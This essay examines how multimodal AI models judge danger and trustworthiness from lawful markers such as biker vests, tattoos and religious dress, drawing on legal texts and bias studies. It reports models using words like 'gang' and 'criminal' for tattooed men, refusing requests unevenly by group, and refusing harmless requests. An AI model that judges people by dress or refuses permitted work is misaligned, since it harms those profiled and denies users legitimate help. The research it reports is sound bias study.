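# How Lawful Dress, Tattoos and Religious Clothing Affect AI Judgments of Risk and Threat

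## What the models are asked to judge, and which markers are at issue

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images and text and answer in text. People use them to caption photographs, read documents and describe scenes, but also to judge the people shown, such as whether a visitor looks like a threat or a job candidate seems trustworthy. Research on bias in these judgments has dealt mostly with race and gender. Lawful dress, tattoos and religious clothing are just as visible in images but have received far less attention.

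Suppose a man in a leather vest with motorcycle club patches walks up to a front door at four in the afternoon, rings the bell and waits. The doorbell camera sends a few frames to a multimodal model, along with the maker's prewritten instruction to describe the visitor and decide whether to alert the owner. The man may be delivering a carburetor, or he may be the owner's brother-in-law, but the model has only the frames and the instruction to go on.

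### From a frame to an answer

The frame first passes through an image encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called vectors. A small connecting layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the written instruction as one sequence and produces an answer a fragment of a word at a time, selecting each fragment from those its training made probable. Unless the maker has connected other tools, the system does not check the man's name or criminal record, so any output about danger comes from the pixels, the wording of the instruction and the associations the two networks learned in training.

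Many image encoders descend from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. As Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, explain, CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training adjusts both so that the vector for each image lies close to the vector for its own caption and far from the other captions in the same batch. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

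cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

Here x is the image vector and c is the caption vector. The value is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, took CLIP's trained image encoder, froze it and attached a language model. LLaVA therefore inherited associations the encoder had learned from captions, along with those the language model had learned from its own training text.

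### How a look comes to stand for danger

Such a system can learn to associate bikers with crime without anyone writing a rule about them. Training moves its representation of a picture closer to its representation of the words that appeared beside the picture on the web. If news photographers mostly photograph bikers at arrests and clubhouse raids, and not the many who ride to work, the system will associate leather vests with "gang" and "police". Stills from crime films would have the same effect. Because a caption is paired with the whole image, the training signal doesn't indicate whether "gang" refers to the vest, the beard or the handcuffs.

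For race and gender, this is more than a plausible story. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, which researchers have used to train open versions of CLIP. They ran a detector that found about 200 million people large enough to classify, and labeled each one's perceived gender and race or ethnicity automatically. They then pulled out every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection:

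Δ = (share among crime captions − baseline share) / baseline share

Men appeared 57% more often than their baseline share would predict. People the classifier labeled Black appeared 51% more often, and those it labeled Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often, or about three times their baseline share. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

The team also tested whether the gender skew in the captions carried over to the model. For each of some 2,300 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they counted how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of one gender than of the other. A linear relationship between the two measures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias, depending on which set of pictures they used to test it. The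 same test for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white.

Much of the gender bias, then, does not follow from direct counts. Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect association as one possible explanation, where a word takes on a bias from the words it often appears beside. This could matter a great deal for dress. For example, a model could link bikers with murder without any photograph of a biker being paired with the word "murder", if "biker" often appears near "gang" and "gang" near "murder".

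Neither of these studies measured dress. Applying their results to vests and turbans is an inference, but a fairly modest one, since image encoders plainly respond to clothing. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothes when most of the person was out of view. Their race and ethnicity labels also came from crops of the whole person, including headscarves and robes, so part of the large Middle Eastern figure may reflect dress. The published numbers do not separate dress from perceived ethnicity. Hamidieh and colleagues used photographs of faces and still found "terrorist" closest to Middle Eastern men.

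### What counts as a marker

A marker is a lawful, visible sign of a subculture, lifestyle or religion, such as a biker vest, a tattoo, a piercing, a hijab or a turban. The definition excludes skin color, age, sex and face shape, which people do not choose.

The word "chosen" fits some markers better than others. A woman who wears a hijab as a religious duty would not call it a choice in the way that a nose ring is one, and a tattoo may reflect a decision its owner made twenty years ago and now regrets. A vest is also much easier to remove than a neck tattoo. Markers can also correlate with unchosen features. Many men who wear turbans are South Asian, so a model that seems to react to the turban may be reacting to skin color. To find out which, a tester has to change one and hold the other constant.

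The other distinction is between dress and things that bear directly on danger. A vest or a turban expresses what the wearer belongs to or believes, while a gun in his hand affects what he could do in the next minute, whatever he is wearing. A visible weapon is therefore not a marker, even where carrying one is legal, and a model is right to mention it. The same is true of conduct, such as trying the door handle or walking around the house to look in at the windows. Some cases are harder to classify. Observant Sikhs may carry a kirpan, a religious article in the form of a blade. A patch on a vest may name a club whose members have criminal convictions, so some people will want to treat this sign of membership as evidence of danger too. Most markers, such as a sleeve of tattooed roses, raise no such difficulty.

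### Four levels of output

A model can respond to the man at the door in ways that commit it to very different things.

| Level | Output for the man in the vest | What would show whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the clothing | "A man in a black leather vest with patches is at the door." | The frame itself |
| Attributing a trait | "He looks intimidating and may belong to a gang." | Facts about the man that the frame does not contain |
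| Giving a risk score | "Threat level: 7 out of 10." | A record of how often visitors with that score did harm |
| Taking an action | The owner's phone buzzes: "Suspicious person at your door." | Whether the alert was worth its cost to the owner and the visitor |

Anyone with the frame can check a description against it, but a description can also imply a judgment. "A man in a gang vest" reads like a remark about clothing but implies that the man belongs to a gang. A risk judgment is any output that rates or implies how dangerous, criminal or untrustworthy a person is. Calling the man a gang member because of his vest is both a risk judgment and an ungrounded inference, which is a claim about a person that the input does not support.

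The score is often the least scientific of the four, even though it looks the most rigorous. A weather service can check its forecasts of a 70% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on those days. A doorbell model that outputs 7 out of 10 usually has no such record, and without one the 7 is no more precise than a word like "risky".

A model that takes actions, such as sending the alert or calling a guard, is an agent. Agents tend to act when a score reaches a threshold, so bias changes what they do only if it moves the score across that threshold. Suppose the maker sets the system to alert at 6 or above, and the man scores 5 in a plain jacket and 6.5 in the vest. Two frames that are alike except for the vest form a counterfactual pair, and the difference between the two outputs is the marker effect, here 1.5 points. The vest is enough to trigger an alert. If the scores had been 2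 and 3.5, the bias would have been just as large, but no alert would have gone out. The owner sees only alerts and so could not discover the bias in either case.

The level a model reaches depends heavily on the request. CLIP lets developers write their own categories. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI's auditors added "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" to a list of labels for photographs of faces, the model sorted 16.5% of the men into crime-related classes. It could not have done so without those labels. A doorbell maker gives its model a similar option by writing "is this person suspicious?" into the instruction, but not by writing "is anyone trying to force the door?"

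### Which markers the law protects

Religious dress has the strongest legal protection. In its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission notes that EU non-discrimination law applies to any scoring of people that is based on a protected ground or indirectly discriminates against a protected group. It lists age, religion, racial or ethnic origin, and sex as examples of protected grounds. A system that scored women in hijabs as riskier could therefore break the law even if it never used the word "Muslim". Tattoos and motorcycle gear are not among the examples. A wearer would generally need to connect them to a protected ground, as someone with a religious tattoo might.

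Washington State has gone slightly further than this general position to protect bikers. The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to motorcycle profiling* (2011) became law on April 13 of that year. The current text, the Washington State Legislature's *Motorcycle profiling*, defines profiling as unlawfully treating someone's motorcycle, or their "motorcycle-related paraphernalia", as a factor in deciding to stop, question, arrest or search them. A patched vest fits that wording well. But the statute's duties are mild. The state's police training commission must cover profiling in basic training, and local agencies must add a statement condemning it to their policies.

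The statute does not ban motorcycle profiling outright, though legislators have tried to add a ban. The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to motorcycle profiling* would have forbidden officers to profile motorcyclists and given victims an entitlement. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1152* (2019) opens with the same ban. Riders from across the state came to the hearing, and Kitsap Daily News' *Washington motorcyclists rev support for anti-profiling law in Olympia* contrasted their position with that of people whom civil rights law already protected from being targeted by police for their appearance. Another bill, tracked in LegiScan's *WA SB6130* (2020), died in committee. The 2026 edition of the statute, in Counsel Stack's *Motorcycle profiling* (2026), still opens with the training duty rather than the ban the bills proposed. The statute and the bills all concern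 the police. If the doorbell's owner calls them about the man in the vest, the statute applies to what the officer does next but not to the alert.

European law regulates the model more directly. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The prohibition exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The explanatory Recital 42 states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", and lists nationality, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot be the sole basis for a prediction. Dress is not on the list, but the European Commission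 treats the list as illustrative, and a person's vest would seem to belong there as much as their car. The Commission also counts it as profiling when a system builds a profile of a group, such as "gangsters", and applies it to an individual.

A police force that ranked passersby by how much they looked like gang members would probably break the law. The doorbell probably would not, for reasons largely unrelated to the vest. The owner is not a "deployer" under the Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. The maker is still a provider, but the European Commission reads the ban as excluding private parties who protect their own interests in the ordinary course of business, where any link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A maker who advertised a camera that spots burglars by their looks would find it harder to show that the link fits that description. The word "solely"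 narrows the ban further, since a system that also weighs conduct at the door may escape it if the conduct plays a real and substantial part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal analyses, likewise concludes that the provision is limited and does not outlaw crime prediction as such.

These readings have had little testing. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are non-binding. The prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under any of them.

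A neighboring ban, Article 5(1)(g), forbids systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their religion, among other things. The European Commission gives inferring religion from tattoos or faces as an example of what the ban covers, but it does not regard sorting people by clothes or accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", as biometric. The provision therefore prohibits inferring religion from a tattoo but not from a headscarf, even though a headscarf is a much better clue. Non-discrimination law still applies to how a system uses the inferred religion.

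Lawmakers amended Article 5 in the summer of 2026 but left point (d) unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These bans began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which is more relevant to markers. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, which includes religious belief, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends that permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, under strict safeguards and only where synthetic or anonymized data would not do. It gives a company a legal basis for using such data to test whether a hijab raises its camera's threat score, but does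 not require the company to run that test.

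## Three views of what a model should do with a person's appearance

A company that tests its camera and finds that a hijab raises the threat score still has to decide what the score should be. Some people would say the model should not give a threat score at all. Others would want the woman to get the same score she gets with her head uncovered. Still others, drawing on economics and the debate over police profiling, would let the hijab affect the score as much as the statistics support, which may be not at all.

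To state the differences exactly, let f(x, m) be the model's output, where x is everything in the frame except the marker, and m is 1 if the person wears the marker and 0 if not.

Decline to judge: f(x, m) = "the picture doesn't show this", whenever x contains only appearance

Same verdict: f(x, 1) = f(x, 0)

Weigh the marker: f(x, m) = P(harm | x, m)

The last expression is the probability that the person does harm, given everything visible, including the marker. Weighing the marker gives the same result as ignoring it only if the marker adds no information about harm beyond what the rest of the frame shows.

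Declining to judge also satisfies the same-verdict equation, but only if the model declines evenly, which developers can't assume. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for keywords describing people in pictures. The model refused 4% to 6% of the time when the person was obese, about five times its rate for the other groups in that comparison.

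### Declining to judge

The case for declining is that a photograph of someone standing still contains no evidence about what they will do. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a scoring rule. Of its 7,405 test items, which combine pictures with questions, 378 concern bias. These vary a person's gender, age, race, clothing, facial expression and "special cues", which include tattoos and visible disabilities. The questions ask either for a decision about the person, such as a risk assessment or whether to hire them, or for a judgment of a trait, such as trustworthiness or intelligence.

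The team deliberately left out anything else that might support an answer, such as a qualification or a documented act, so the right response is to recognize that the picture is not enough and refuse to answer. By this standard, calling the man in a plain jacket trustworthy is as much a mistake as calling the man in the vest a threat.

OpenAI has trained its models along these lines since they could first take images, though its original reasons were more tentative. *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the version of GPT-4 that could take images, lists "who is more dangerous?" among the questions that typically can't be answered from a picture of a person. Testers had found that early versions often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her body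 weight. OpenAI then made the model refuse such requests about people. It called this "a conservative approach" and hoped that later models might answer questions about people in low-risk contexts.

These are two different arguments for refusing. If the information isn't in the picture, even a better model couldn't find it, so the refusal should be permanent. If the problem is that current models rely on stereotypes, the refusal is a precaution that a better model might not need. Liu and colleagues use the first argument, while OpenAI's card contains both.

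A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) separated inferences about a speaker that audio could not support from those it plausibly could. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for unsupported inferences, such as those about a speaker's intelligence, religious beliefs, personality or criminal history. The model should answer questions about accent and nationality, but with a hedge, such as "they sound like they have a British accent". The trained model handled these requests correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an early version.

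The same test would give different results for some traits if it were applied to pictures. A hijab reveals much more about a person's religion than a voice does, so a hedged "she appears to be Muslim" might be acceptable for a picture even though the audio equivalent was not. A guess about criminal history would be harder to justify, because a leather vest is much weaker evidence of a conviction than a hijab is of a faith.

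By April 2025, refusal had become fairly reliable on OpenAI's own tests. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 0.99 on ordinary requests for ungrounded inferences and 0.92 on adversarial ones, where 1 means it refused every time. The scores for o4-mini were 0.95 and 0.81. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* set o3's retirement from ChatGPT for August 26, 2026, so these figures are now historical. The tests also used requests like "who is more dangerous?", and a model that refuses to answer that question may still send an alert when an instruction gives it the option.

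The main practical problem with declining to judge is that a doorbell camera must either send an alert or not, so its software has to treat a refusal as one or the other. If a refusal triggers no alert, the system treats every visitor as harmless, and if it triggers one, the owner gets an alert for every parcel delivery. The best reply is that the maker should ask the model about conduct, such as an attempt to force the door, which it can report without making any judgment about bikers. This works well for doorbells but helps less when someone has to choose among people who have done nothing yet, as when a guard can search only some of the people in a line.

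Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse harmless requests. In a test described in OpenAI's system card for o3, the model complied with 84% of harmless text prompts that touched on safety topics, such as a request to translate a sentence about bombs into Spanish.

### The same verdict with or without the marker

Others accept that models will sometimes have to judge people, but want to control what those judgments depend on. For example, a man who walks around a house looking in the windows merits the same alert whether he is wearing a vest or a cardigan.

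Howard and colleagues used this standard to measure bias. They had models rate people in synthetic pictures, both as job candidates and on their job performance. Each set of pictures kept occupation and setting closely matched but varied the people's perceived race, gender or physical characteristics. The team reasoned that, with everything else held constant, the ratings "should ideally be the same across all social groups".

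Howard and colleagues wrote that they would not recommend rating people by photograph, and that no one could check the accuracy of the ratings because human annotators probably couldn't do the task either. They were interested only in how the ratings differed. Someone can use the same-verdict standard to test a model and still think that the deployed model should decline to rate people.

Their standard is also slightly weaker than the equation above, because it compares distributions of ratings and not individual pairs. Suppose a vest raises one man's threat score from 4 to 6 and lowers another's from 6 to 4. The two distributions match, since each contains one 4 and one 6, but the vest changed both men's scores. To find out whether the marker affected a particular person's score, a tester has to compare the two ratings in that person's counterfactual pair.

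OpenAI's general rule on fairness is closer to the same-verdict view than to declining. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". When models help users make decisions, they should apply the same standards to similar cases and should not discriminate on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. The rule has "root" authority, which means neither users nor the companies building products on the models can override it.

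In OpenAI's example of the rule, a user asks the model to grade a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, and the model gives it 5 out of 5. If the user then submits the same proof under the name Maria, the model should give it a 5 again, and a 4.5 would violate the rule.

The example is easy because a student's name has no bearing on whether a proof is valid. Dress is harder, and the rule does not mention it. The rule seems to cover a hijab as a sign of religion, but it covers a biker vest only if the vest is an irrelevant detail, and people disagree about whether it is. The model also isn't supposed to avoid facts about groups. In OpenAI's next example, it reports average SAT scores by ethnicity when a user asks for them.

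A separate rule in the Model Spec covers danger, and its examples depend on conduct and circumstances. In one, a user writes that someone is hanging around outside their home late at night and won't leave. OpenAI wants the model to advise calling emergency services, but not to announce that it is contacting the police itself. The user doesn't mention the stranger's clothes, so the advice rests on the late hour and the refusal to leave.

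In another example, the model is given live video of a kitchen. It should stay silent when the user walks away from a lit stove, but speak when dark smoke starts to rise from the pan. In unclear cases, OpenAI wants the model to wait for "sufficient signal that danger is imminent". By the same reasoning, a doorbell model would say nothing alarming about a man who rings and waits, but would warn the owner if the man took out a crowbar.

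The rules on fairness and on preventing harm both have root authority, and OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. So even if a vest were weak evidence of danger, a model following the document would apparently have to keep quiet about it. This is an inference from the general rule, since OpenAI gives no example of this conflict.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since then. According to its release notes, the December 2025 revision mostly concerned teenagers. The August 18, 2026 revision covered teenagers again, false or unsupported premises, and how models describe their own limits. Neither summary mentions fairness, though both refer to other small edits. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described the document as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go", so these rules are not evidence of how the models behave.

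The same-verdict view also has a weakness, because two equal scores can both be wrong. A model that rated everyone 9 out of 10 would pass the test. If the man at the door scores 5 in a jacket and 6.5 in the vest, a developer could equalize the scores by lowering the second or raising the first. Raising the first would send the owner an alert whichever the man wore.

### Weighing the marker

The argument for weighing a visible marker is that it might improve warnings that protect people. If the marker did help identify dangerous visitors, a model that ignored it would either miss some of them or bother more innocent people to catch the same number.

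Economists call this kind of reasoning statistical discrimination and have studied it for half a century. Edmund Phelps gave an early account in 1972, more to explain the practice than to recommend it. In his account, an employer who cannot cheaply find out how good an applicant is may use the average of the applicant's group as a stand-in, even without disliking anyone.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that decisions about individuals nearly always rest on generalizations, even when they look like individual assessments. His argument seriously challenges the distinction between dress and conduct. A man trying a door handle may be a burglar or an owner who has lost his keys, and people find the act suspicious because of what it usually means. If that inference is legitimate, then wearing a vest differs from trying a door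 handle only in how much it reveals, and anyone who wants to exclude the vest needs a reason other than that the evidence is statistical.

Mathias Risse, a philosopher, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, applied similar reasoning to policing in 2004. They argued that racial profiling can be justified when group membership correlates with a type of crime and profiling helps to reduce that crime. They attributed much of the harm people associate with profiling to the wider racism around it. The psychologist Lee Jussim makes a more empirical argument that ordinary beliefs about groups often match measured differences fairly well, and that people mostly set those beliefs aside once they know something about the individual. His evidence comes largely from groups defined by race, sex and similar traits, so it provides little direct support for beliefs about bikers or people with tattoos.

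None of this work was about AI models that read photographs, and it does not excuse the existing ones. To weigh the marker honestly, someone needs to know how often people in vests do harm at front doors, compared with other visitors who arrive at the same hour and behave the same way. Web captions do not contain that information. Girrbach and colleagues found that crime-related captions skewed toward people labeled Middle Eastern, but that skew reflects what websites published, not how often anyone committed a crime. A model that learned from such captions could be badly wrong even by the standards of someone who thinks profiling is acceptable.

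There are two main replies to the weighers. The first is that harmful intent is so rare among visitors that even an informative marker may barely change the probability that a particular visitor intends harm. The second is that a profile can be accurate on average and still place nearly all of its burden on innocent people, and on the same ones each time. A driver whom the police stop once because of his vest loses ten minutes, but a man who wears one every day may come to expect being stopped. Schauer himself worried that people give traits like race more weight than the statistics justify, and he thought this could be a reason to exclude such traits even when they carry some information.

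Those who think a model should weigh appearance seem right that conduct and appearance are both statistical evidence. This means that a marker such as a tattoo could be evidence of risk, but it takes data to show whether a particular marker is.

### Five cases

The entries below are inferences from the three views and not published positions.

| Case | Decline to judge | Same verdict | Weigh the marker |
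|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a biker vest waits at a school gate | Describe him; offer no opinion on whether he is a danger | Alert only for conduct that would also trigger an alert about a father in a suit | Raise the score only if records link vests to harm at schools |
| A person wears a ski mask on a slope | Describe the skier | Same output as for a bare-faced skier | Give it almost no weight, since masks are ordinary there |
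| A person wears a ski mask in a bank | Report that a customer has covered his face; don't guess why | Depends on whether covering the face is dress or conduct | Give it real weight, since few customers have a reason to wear one |
| A job applicant's photo shows a neck tattoo | Assess the résumé; refuse to rate honesty from the photo | Same rating as with the tattoo edited out | Count it only if it predicts conduct at work beyond what the résumé shows |
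| A woman in a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes, stands in an airport queue | Give no threat rating | Same screening and identity check as everyone else | Count it only if data supports it and the law allows it |

The three views disagree about the vest much less than one might expect. Without records of harm at school gates, someone who would weigh appearance as evidence has no reason to treat the man in the vest differently from the father in the suit, and concludes that he is probably there to pick up his daughter.

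The ski mask offers the best case for letting a model weigh appearance, though it isn't strictly a marker, since it doesn't signal a subculture, a lifestyle or a religion. A ski mask is no sign of risk on a ski slope but a considerable one at a bank teller's window, and a model that had to give the same verdict with and without it would be bad at guarding a bank. Those who want the same verdict regardless of appearance can reply that hiding one's face from the cameras is an action, like trying a door handle, and that a model may therefore react to it.

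But a niqab covers the face, as a robber's mask does. If a model counts covering the face as conduct, it will flag a woman following her religion along with the robber. The most workable answer is probably to base the rule on what the setting requires. An airport needs to match each face to a passport, so an officer can ask any traveler to show their face at the identity check, in private if necessary. The request applies equally to a niqab, a motorcycle helmet and a surgical mask, and none of them needs a threat score. A bank can have a similar rule for everyone at the counter. This works nearly as well there as treating a mask as a sign of risk, and the model doesn't have to guess the woman's intentions.

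When a model declines to judge a job applicant from a photograph, the employer loses very little, because a résumé and references are better evidence of how the applicant will work. Some employers don't want visible tattoos on staff who meet customers, but that is a dress code rather than a risk judgment.

All three views allow the model to describe what people are wearing, and the best argument for doing so comes from blind users. The GPT-4V card describes a trial with Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for people with impaired vision. By September 2023, about 16,000 testers were requesting some 25,000 image descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves. OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let the product describe faces and people without naming them. A blind homeowner has the same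 interest in knowing that the man at the door is wearing a leather vest with patches, and leaving out the vest to avoid stereotyping him would only make the description less useful to her.

All three views also treat exaggeration as a mistake. A model that raises a man's threat score because of his vest, without data to support the increase, has judged something it should have declined to judge, treated two similar men differently, and given the vest more weight than the evidence supports.

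### Five questions that divide the views

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts that people can investigate.

1. Do models actually react to lawful markers when they judge danger? If the marker effect is close to zero, the choice between the views matters little in practice. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested gave the right response on only about half of the bias items, but those items mix clothing and tattoos with race, age and gender.

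2. Are any markers informative about danger, once the model has taken conduct and setting into account? Only the weighers need the answer to be yes. If it is no, their view and the same-verdict view recommend the same output.

3. Do biased readings change what an agent does? A biased score harms the man at the door only if something happens as a result.

4. Can a test isolate the marker? The same-verdict view depends on this most, because its standard assumes a pair of pictures in which nothing else has changed. An edit that removes a turban may also alter the hair, the lighting or the apparent ethnicity of the man who wore it.

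5. Can training remove the marker effect at an acceptable cost? Refusal may be the easiest behavior to teach, but Liu and colleagues found that models with better scores on safety and bias often refused more harmless requests as well. A doorbell model that had learned to say nothing about a man in a vest might also say nothing when he started on the lock.

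## Do models read danger into dress and tattoos?

Multimodal models judge people differently depending on what they wear, but the tests showing this mostly measured judgments of traits like wealth and competence, and there is much less evidence about danger itself. In the best-controlled test, models rated young people worse in streetwear and everyone worse in worn-out clothes, while a facial tattoo made almost no difference on average. When models could write freely, they used words such as "gang" and "criminal" disproportionately for tattooed men.

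### Changing one thing about a face

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. The team generated 500 photorealistic faces and used an image editor to change one feature of each at a time, such as the hair, glasses or outfit. Each edited image and its original form a counterfactual pair. The researchers showed 15,726 of the roughly 25,000 resulting images to six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

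For each picture, a model chose between two descriptions of the person, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" or "wealthy" and "poor". There were 25 such choices. The instruction told the model to go only by visible appearance and added that there was no correct answer, which discouraged refusals. The team asked each question 12 times, varying the order and labels of the options and the random seed, because the layout of a question can affect a model's choice. They then calculated:

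φ = favorable answers / valid answers

Δ = φ(edited picture) − φ(original picture)

Suppose a model labels a man honest in 9 of 12 answers, so φ is 0.75. When a tattoo is added to his face, the model labels him honest in 8 of 12, so φ falls to 0.67 and the shift, Δ, is −0.08. A positive shift means the edit made the person look better, whereas a higher threat score is worse.

The team averaged these shifts over all 25 choices, all six models and all the faces in a group. Each model gave 300 answers for each picture, so an average shift of 0.01 means three more favorable answers out of 300.

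| Edit | Young adults | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial tattoo | −0.019 | +0.022 | +0.069 |
| Multiple piercings | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Single nose piercing | +0.005 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |

Kolli and colleagues report that tattoos produced an average shift toward favorable answers of +0.012 to +0.024, depending on how they grouped the faces. The +0.024 figure gives the three age groups equal weight, although there were 260 young adults and only 116 elderly people. Weighting every face equally gives about +0.012, or three or four extra favorable answers out of 300. The result is surprising because the only tattoo tested was on the face, where it is hardest to overlook.

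That small average combines effects in opposite directions. The tattoo slightly lowered young adults' scores but raised elderly people's by much more. It raised women's scores by 0.033 and had no statistically significant effect on men's. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the overall average.

Averages can also hide large shifts in individual cases. Across all the edits, not just the markers, the shift was about zero in 68% of cases but at least 0.25, or three answers out of 12, in 18%. For Gemma 3, one of two Google models tested, 30% of cases had shifts that large. A doorbell camera with that pattern could treat most tattooed visitors as if they had no tattoos and still send false alerts about a few.

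### Trust, unruliness and clothing

The word pairs closest to a risk judgment were "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" and "honest" or "fraudulent". Averaged over all the edits, the models' choices within both pairs barely changed. The biggest shifts were toward "stylish" over "unstylish" (+0.244) and "wealthy" over "poor" (+0.114). Models evidently rely on appearance most when the question is about appearance or status.

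This is some evidence against a large marker effect on trust, but it is not conclusive, because opposite effects could cancel out. For example, a suit might make people look more honest while ragged clothes make them look less honest. The team checked for this by measuring the size of the shifts regardless of direction. Shifts on the interpersonal choices, which include trust and honesty, were at most half as large as those on the socioeconomic and appearance choices, so cancellation is probably not the whole explanation. But edits such as hair color and makeup dominate these averages and could hide a real effect of tattoos on trust.

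None of the 25 choices is about whether a person is dangerous. The closest are "obedient" or "unruly" and "peaceful" or "controversial", though a model could reasonably call a man with a tattooed face controversial without implying that he is violent. Kolli and colleagues grouped both pairs with two others as "behavioral" judgments. On average, these were more sensitive to appearance than judgments of personality or trust, but less sensitive than judgments of wealth and style. The choices closest to danger may therefore be more prone to bias than those about honesty.

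Clothing had much larger effects than tattoos or piercings, but these effects are harder to interpret. The original pictures showed only head and shoulders, while the team generated full-body portraits to show whole outfits. Each clothing shift therefore combines the effect of the clothes with the effect of seeing more of the person.

Comparing one outfit with another avoids most of this problem. Young adults scored −0.067 in streetwear and +0.021 in casual clothes, a gap of 0.088. The gap was 0.076 for middle-aged people and 0.080 for elderly people. Streetwear therefore lowered scores by about 0.08 at every age compared with casual clothes, even though it appears harmful only to the young and middle-aged in the table. A gap of 0.08 means roughly 24 fewer favorable answers out of 300, several times the average effect of a facial tattoo.

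Worn-out clothes lower the score even more, by between 0.195 and 0.245 compared with casual ones, but they are mainly a sign of poverty rather than of a subculture. Streetwear is the better stand-in for a biker vest because people wear both partly to show what they belong to. Even so, the score averages judgments of style, wealth and intelligence, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would regard the wearer as a threat.

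Judgments of wealth and appearance shifted 42% less in Gemma 4, the newest model tested, than in Gemma 3, and judgments of personality shifted up to 58% less. The Gemma 4 version had only about 4 billion active parameters, compared with Gemma 3's 12 billion, so greater size can't explain the improvement. One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about older models apply to newer ones.

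### What models write about tattooed people

The 2024 audit by Howard and colleagues found much stronger signs of bias against tattooed people, because it looked at what models write as well as what they choose. The team collected more than 57 million responses from five open models to 171,000 synthetic pictures, and a smaller set from GPT-4o. Many of the pictures showed people who were skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed. The audit therefore compared tattooed people with these other groups, not with the same people without tattoos.

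The prompts asked models to describe the picture, write a backstory for the person, speak as that person, or list five keywords about them. For each group, the team then looked for words that were unusually common:

s(w) = log₂(rate of word w for the group / rate of word w for the other groups)

A word was included in a group's list if s(w) was at least 1, which means the models used it at least twice as often for that group as for everyone else. For example, if "gang" appeared 20 times per 100,000 words about tattooed men and 10 times per 100,000 words about everyone else, its score would be 1. A word also had to appear at least 10 times in text about the group, or three times for GPT-4o.

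The team then had a version of GPT-4 pick out the words that could reflect stereotypes. On a sample of 300 words, human annotators agreed with 82% of the model's choices, but it caught only 29% of the words they had marked. The published lists therefore probably omit many stereotypes.

All six models' lists for tattooed men include "gang" and "biker". LLaVA-7b's list also includes "ex-con", "thief" and "dangerous", while GPT-4o's includes "violent", "criminal" and "underworld". For tattooed women, three of the open models list mostly sexual words, such as "seductive" and "nude", though InstructBLIP's list includes "gang" and "prison". This loosely fits Kolli and colleagues' finding that a facial tattoo raised women's scores but not men's.

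Race also affected the wording. GPT-4o's list for tattooed Black people includes "gangs", "criminal" and "warfare". Its list for tattooed White people includes "gangs" and "corrupt", but also "individualistic", "alternative" and "motorcyclist". The words for tattooed Asian people are mostly about Japanese tradition, such as "samurai" and "irezumi", a style of tattooing.

Some of the crime words probably come from fiction. The team pooled the answers to all five prompts, including the one that presented the person as a character and asked for a backstory. The lists for tattooed people also contain "vampire", "pirate" and "demonic", which are unlikely to come from plain descriptions of an office worker. A model that gives a tattooed character a criminal past may be following the conventions of crime novels. This is still stereotyping, but it doesn't show that the same model would tell a homeowner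 that a tattooed visitor is a gang member.

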